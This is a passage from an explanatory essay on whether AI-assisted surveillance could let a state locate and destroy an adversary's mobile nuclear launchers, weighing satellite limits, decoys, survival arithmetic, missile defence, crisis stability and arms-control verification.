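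That leaves only minutes to check whether a warning is real. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack that did not exist, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, retells the case and argues that states more confident in their second strike have less reason to take such risks with AI. He acknowledges there is not yet enough evidence to test this.

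Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system that almost works could be more dangerous than one that does, because it leaves both sides unsure whether the launchers are safe. Lalwani and Winter-Levy similarly said, in an interview with Rodriguez recorded in November 2025, that AI could lead to arms races, riskier postures and shorter decision times even if it never made a disarming strike possible.

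### The case that launchers can be found

*Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2014) argues that most analysts overrate how well mobile missiles hide. In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a truck-mounted intercontinental missile, and the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack such targets. According to a declassified official history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50% to 75% of the force.

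The programme could exploit the launchers' routines. The SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons, so it could use only certain roads. Its launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a support vehicle and at least one guard vehicle, and the group probably kept in touch by radio. An analyst who listened for long enough could learn that "Location XYZ" in an intercepted message meant a particular launch site. The next message with that name would reveal the launcher's position. The United States also worked on a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but cancelled it when the Cold War ended.

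Long and Green consider the 1991 Scud hunt a poor guide to a hunt for nuclear missiles. Nobody had studied in advance how the Scuds usually operated, and relying on landlines and couriers, as Iraq did, would be slow and risky for nuclear forces. A Scud also weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, and a nuclear strike doesn't require such an exact position for its target.

The results of the American effort against mobile missiles are still secret. The official history devotes two pages to it, but censors removed both pages. The 50% to 75% figure was a goal, and meeting it would still have left up to half of the launchers. Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded.

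Bracken argues that searchers can now watch a target far more often by combining drone video, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and informants. AI would direct these sources and work out the launcher's position from what they collect. Because the search would not rely on a single sensor, an informant at the base may expose a decoy that deceives a satellite camera.

The attacker also has to hit a launcher that may drive off while the weapon is in flight. Geist and Lohn cite RAND calculations that, if a missile takes ten minutes to arrive, covering one launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads. Accurate cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two warheads, but moving them into position could alarm the other side.

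### Too few pictures of launchers

Loss and Johnson (2019) argued in *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?* that image recognition would not become reliable enough for a disarming strike. There are plenty of pictures of commercial trucks to train a model on, but few confirmed pictures of nuclear launchers. If a training set has 10,000 trucks and 100 launchers, a model that labels everything a truck is right 99% of the time but finds no launchers.

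Developers can add artificial pictures of launchers to the training data or penalise missed launchers more heavily during training. Loss and Johnson reply that artificial pictures will make the model report more ordinary trucks as launchers. The attacker gets only one attempt, so it can't correct the model after a failure. The chance that one warhead survives should make any leader hesitate.

Kallenborn (2019), in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*, replied three weeks later that the software would not work alone. Spies and drones can collect more training data, and analysts can check a suspected launcher against other images or send a drone to look. The attacker can also wait for a brief period when it knows enough about where the launchers are, so it doesn't need to track every one all the time. Even the possibility of such a period could frighten the other side into dangerous moves.

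The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Loss and Johnson accept that a leader might think an imperfect system good enough, especially if he trusted missile defence too much, while Kallenborn accepts that AI is unlikely to threaten launchers from day to day.

The scarcity of pictures is probably less of an obstacle now, because simulators can generate them for a known vehicle from any angle. But simulators can't show what an enemy's secret decoys look like. Recognition programs can also still be overconfident. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes an experimental U.S. Air Force program trained to recognise a missile seen at a slant. When tested on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but estimated its success rate at 90%.

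### What satellites can follow

Drones cannot patrol freely over Russia or China in peacetime, so satellites would have to do much of the searching. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that darkness and cloud leave the ground clear enough for satellite cameras to photograph only about 30% of the time on average. They checked the weather for 2021 at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that all four were visible at once for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

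Continuous tracking therefore needs radar. A 2007 American study estimated that 21 large radar satellites could image a given area at one-metre resolution only 20% to 40% of the time. Raising this to 75% would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each. Small radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million, but each covers about a hundredth of the area that a large one does, so matching one large satellite would take about a hundred small ones, at $500 million to $1 billion before launch. Coverage is not much cheaper yet, but a large fleet would pass over each place more often and be harder to destroy.

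A state can also disguise its launchers as ordinary vehicles. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like a common articulated lorry from outside and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran say that analysts could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite images.

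They conclude that a capable state should be able to counter persistent tracking with camouflage, concealment and deception. They are less sure that the state would trust those measures enough to do without more missiles.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian launchers, a third of Iran's force, after years of spying and smuggling drones into the country. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this operation as a closer model for a hunt for nuclear launchers than the Scud campaign. The competing counts from the 2026 war are a reason for caution about Israel's figure.

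CSIS then estimates how China's mobile launchers would fare against an American nuclear strike. If China kept them at their bases, very few would survive. In the 2030s, with its forces on high alert, China would have at most 22 launchers left, with fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS still thinks an attack would be dangerous, partly because the United States would need to keep many warheads in reserve against Russia. It does not discuss decoys, which could raise the number of launchers that survive.

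*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a stronger case for the attacker. Its scenario is set in the mid-2030s, when one country's lead in AI lets it design and build satellites, missiles and missile defences much more cheaply than its rival. The most feasible attack comes without warning in peacetime, when Russian and Chinese launchers are in known garrisons. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast could arrive in under 10 minutes, and the attacker's defences would have to stop any surviving missiles fired in retaliation.

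Tracking and most decoys hardly matter in that scenario. If 10 launchers and 30 dummies stand in one garrison, a single warhead can destroy them all. Decoys help only if the state spreads them out and regularly sends some of its real launchers on patrol.

Pimpale accepts that a defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly but expects the country with better AI to develop countermeasures faster. The assumptions about software already look cautious. The hardware is harder, since one version of the plan needs about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. A country would have trouble hiding the purpose of so many, although Pimpale suggests disguising some space weapons as data centres.

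### How many launchers survive

An invented example shows how decoys can protect launchers. A state has 100 nuclear launchers and 300 decoys, and an attacker has found all 400 but can't tell them apart. The attacker has 200 weapons, each with a 90% chance of destroying its target, and fires them at 200 different targets chosen at random. On average, it targets 50 real launchers and destroys 45, so 55 of the 100 survive.

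As long as there are at least as many targets as weapons, the average number of survivors is

$$S = L\left(1 - \frac{kW}{L+D}\right)$$

$L$ is the number of launchers, $D$ is the number of decoys the attacker has not ruled out, $W$ is the number of weapons and $k$ is the chance that a weapon destroys its target. If the attacker rules out half of the decoys, $D$ falls to 150 and only 28 launchers survive. An attacker who could not rule out any decoys would need 320 weapons instead of 200 to get the same result.

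When the attacker has more weapons than targets, it can fire a second weapon at some of them.

| Decoys ruled out | Targets left | Launchers that survive on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 55 |
| 150 | 250 | 28 |
| 250 | 150 | 7 |
| All 300 | 100 | 1 |

The result depends heavily on the attacker being short of weapons. With 400 weapons, the attacker could hit every launcher and decoy once, and only 10 launchers would survive even if every decoy were perfect. The result also depends on the decoys being far enough apart that each needs its own weapon.

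The false negatives that worry Loss and Johnson matter most when the attacker can otherwise tell launchers from decoys. If it can't, and it finds only 90 of the launchers and 270 of the decoys, it still has more targets than weapons, and 55 launchers survive as before. But if it can rule out all the decoys, missing 10 launchers raises the number of survivors from 1 to about 11. Wrongly rejecting 10 real launchers as decoys would have the same effect.

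Movement may protect launchers as much as decoys do. If the attacker needs three warheads to cover each target, as in one of the RAND calculations, 200 warheads cover only about 67 targets. In that case, 40 launchers survive without decoys and 85 survive with all 300.

### Why a few survivors matter

If each of the 100 launchers has a 1% chance of surviving, an average of one survives. If those chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 100 only 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). At least one launcher is left to fire back the other 63% of the time.

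The 22 launchers in CSIS's estimate would leave China with just under 30 warheads of 425 kilotons each. Pimpale puts current American defences at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of stopping a warhead. Against 30 warheads, the United States could fire two interceptors at 14 of them and one at each of the other 16. If the interceptors fail independently, about 10 warheads would get through on average:

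$$14 \times 0.45^2 + 16 \times 0.45 \approx 10$$

Missile defence can therefore change how many surviving launchers a state needs. A state that expects 28 launchers to survive may feel safe against a rival with 44 interceptors but not against one with thousands. It would then want more missiles or better decoys, even if nobody had become better at finding launchers.

### Whether AI helps the deceiver more

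Geist has argued for years that AI may favour the side that hides. In October 2019, Geist and Blumenthal wrote in *Military Deception* that "technologies of misdirection are winning". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises Geist's view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine" and so allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

The argument draws on the fact that the attacker needs to be right about almost every target, while the defender only has to leave enough doubt. AI could also make false evidence easier to produce. Fetter and Sankaran expect that a state could use generative AI to produce radio traffic that is hard to tell from real traffic, and run hundreds of false transmitters for each real one. Kallenborn suggests robotic decoys, such as undersea drones that imitate a nuclear submarine.

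Chinese troops are already learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them, according to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025).

The evidence on adversarial patches gives little support to Geist's argument. Fetter and Sankaran cite laboratory work in which altered images fooled models the attacker had never seen, and infer that a sophisticated state might defeat a search for launchers in the same way. That work mostly used digital images. Printed patterns have stopped working when viewed from heights far below a satellite's orbit, and they hardly affect radar.

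Physical decoys have a much better record in Iraq and Ukraine, but they needed no AI and mostly fooled people. Their record supports the claim that deception still works against modern sensors, though it provides little evidence about whether AI will give the deceiver a further advantage.

Both sides also get less feedback on nuclear decoys than on dummy howitzers at the front. In Ukraine, each strike can show both sides whether a dummy worked, whereas a nuclear state may never find out whether its decoys deceive anyone. Its rival can study the real launchers for years in peacetime but may not see the wartime decoys until a war begins. Good secrecy would favour the state using decoys, though a single informant could reverse that advantage.

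### Decoys in a crisis

Decoys can make a crisis safer by giving a government reason to wait. If it expects 55 launchers to survive an attack, it has little need to fire on an uncertain warning. The rival also has less to gain by striking first. For this to work, the rival must know that there are many decoys without knowing which vehicles they are. If it doesn't suspect that there are decoys, they may still save launchers during a war but won't help prevent it.

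But a government can't be sure how good its decoys are. It may expect 55 launchers to survive when its rival has ruled out half the decoys and expects 28. If it learns this from a spy during a crisis, it could lose confidence in its decoys, which would be dangerous. It is just as dangerous for an attacker to believe wrongly that its software has identified the decoys, because it may strike and then face far more retaliation than it expected.

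Moving decoys out can also look like preparation for war. Bracken writes that no country has ever moved all its mobile missiles out of their peacetime positions, and warns that doing so could provoke an attack. A rival that can't tell decoys from launchers would see 400 vehicles leave their bases instead of 100. A state could reduce this danger by routinely moving some decoys in peacetime, though that would give its rival more chances to study them.

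Decoys may also endanger people who live near them. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) raises the question of who is responsible when those people are harmed. The question matters more for nuclear forces, because a dummy parked near a town could draw a warhead of several hundred kilotons.

### Counting launchers under a treaty

Arms control works partly by letting each side count the other's weapons. Fetter and Sankaran point out that the satellites a state uses to plan an attack can also help it check whether another state is keeping to a treaty. A decoy that hinders attack planning can also hinder this monitoring. In the example, a rival's satellites would count 400 launchers when there are only 100, and the rival might build more weapons to prepare for all 400. A state could also hide extra launchers among its declared decoys.

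On-site inspections could solve much of this. Suppose a state declares 100 launchers and 300 decoys, but 10 of the declared decoys are real launchers. Inspectors who open 20 declared decoys at random have about an even chance of finding at least one launcher. Inspectors need to learn how many launchers there are without learning where they will be later, so the state could move its launchers and decoys after each visit. Launchers disguised as ordinary lorries would be much harder to count, because inspectors could not search every lorry in the country.

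The framework for such inspections has weakened now that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, has expired. China is on course to expand its arsenal from roughly 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026).

It would also be difficult to limit the search itself by treaty. Bracken notes that satellites could count missiles during the Cold War, but much of the tracking of launchers now happens inside data centres, and a picture of the building doesn't show what the software does. Geist and Lohn suggest a verifiable ban on basing the weapons needed for a disarming strike within a certain distance of the other side's launchers. The ban would give a state more warning of an attack, and inspectors could check compliance without knowing which launchers were real.
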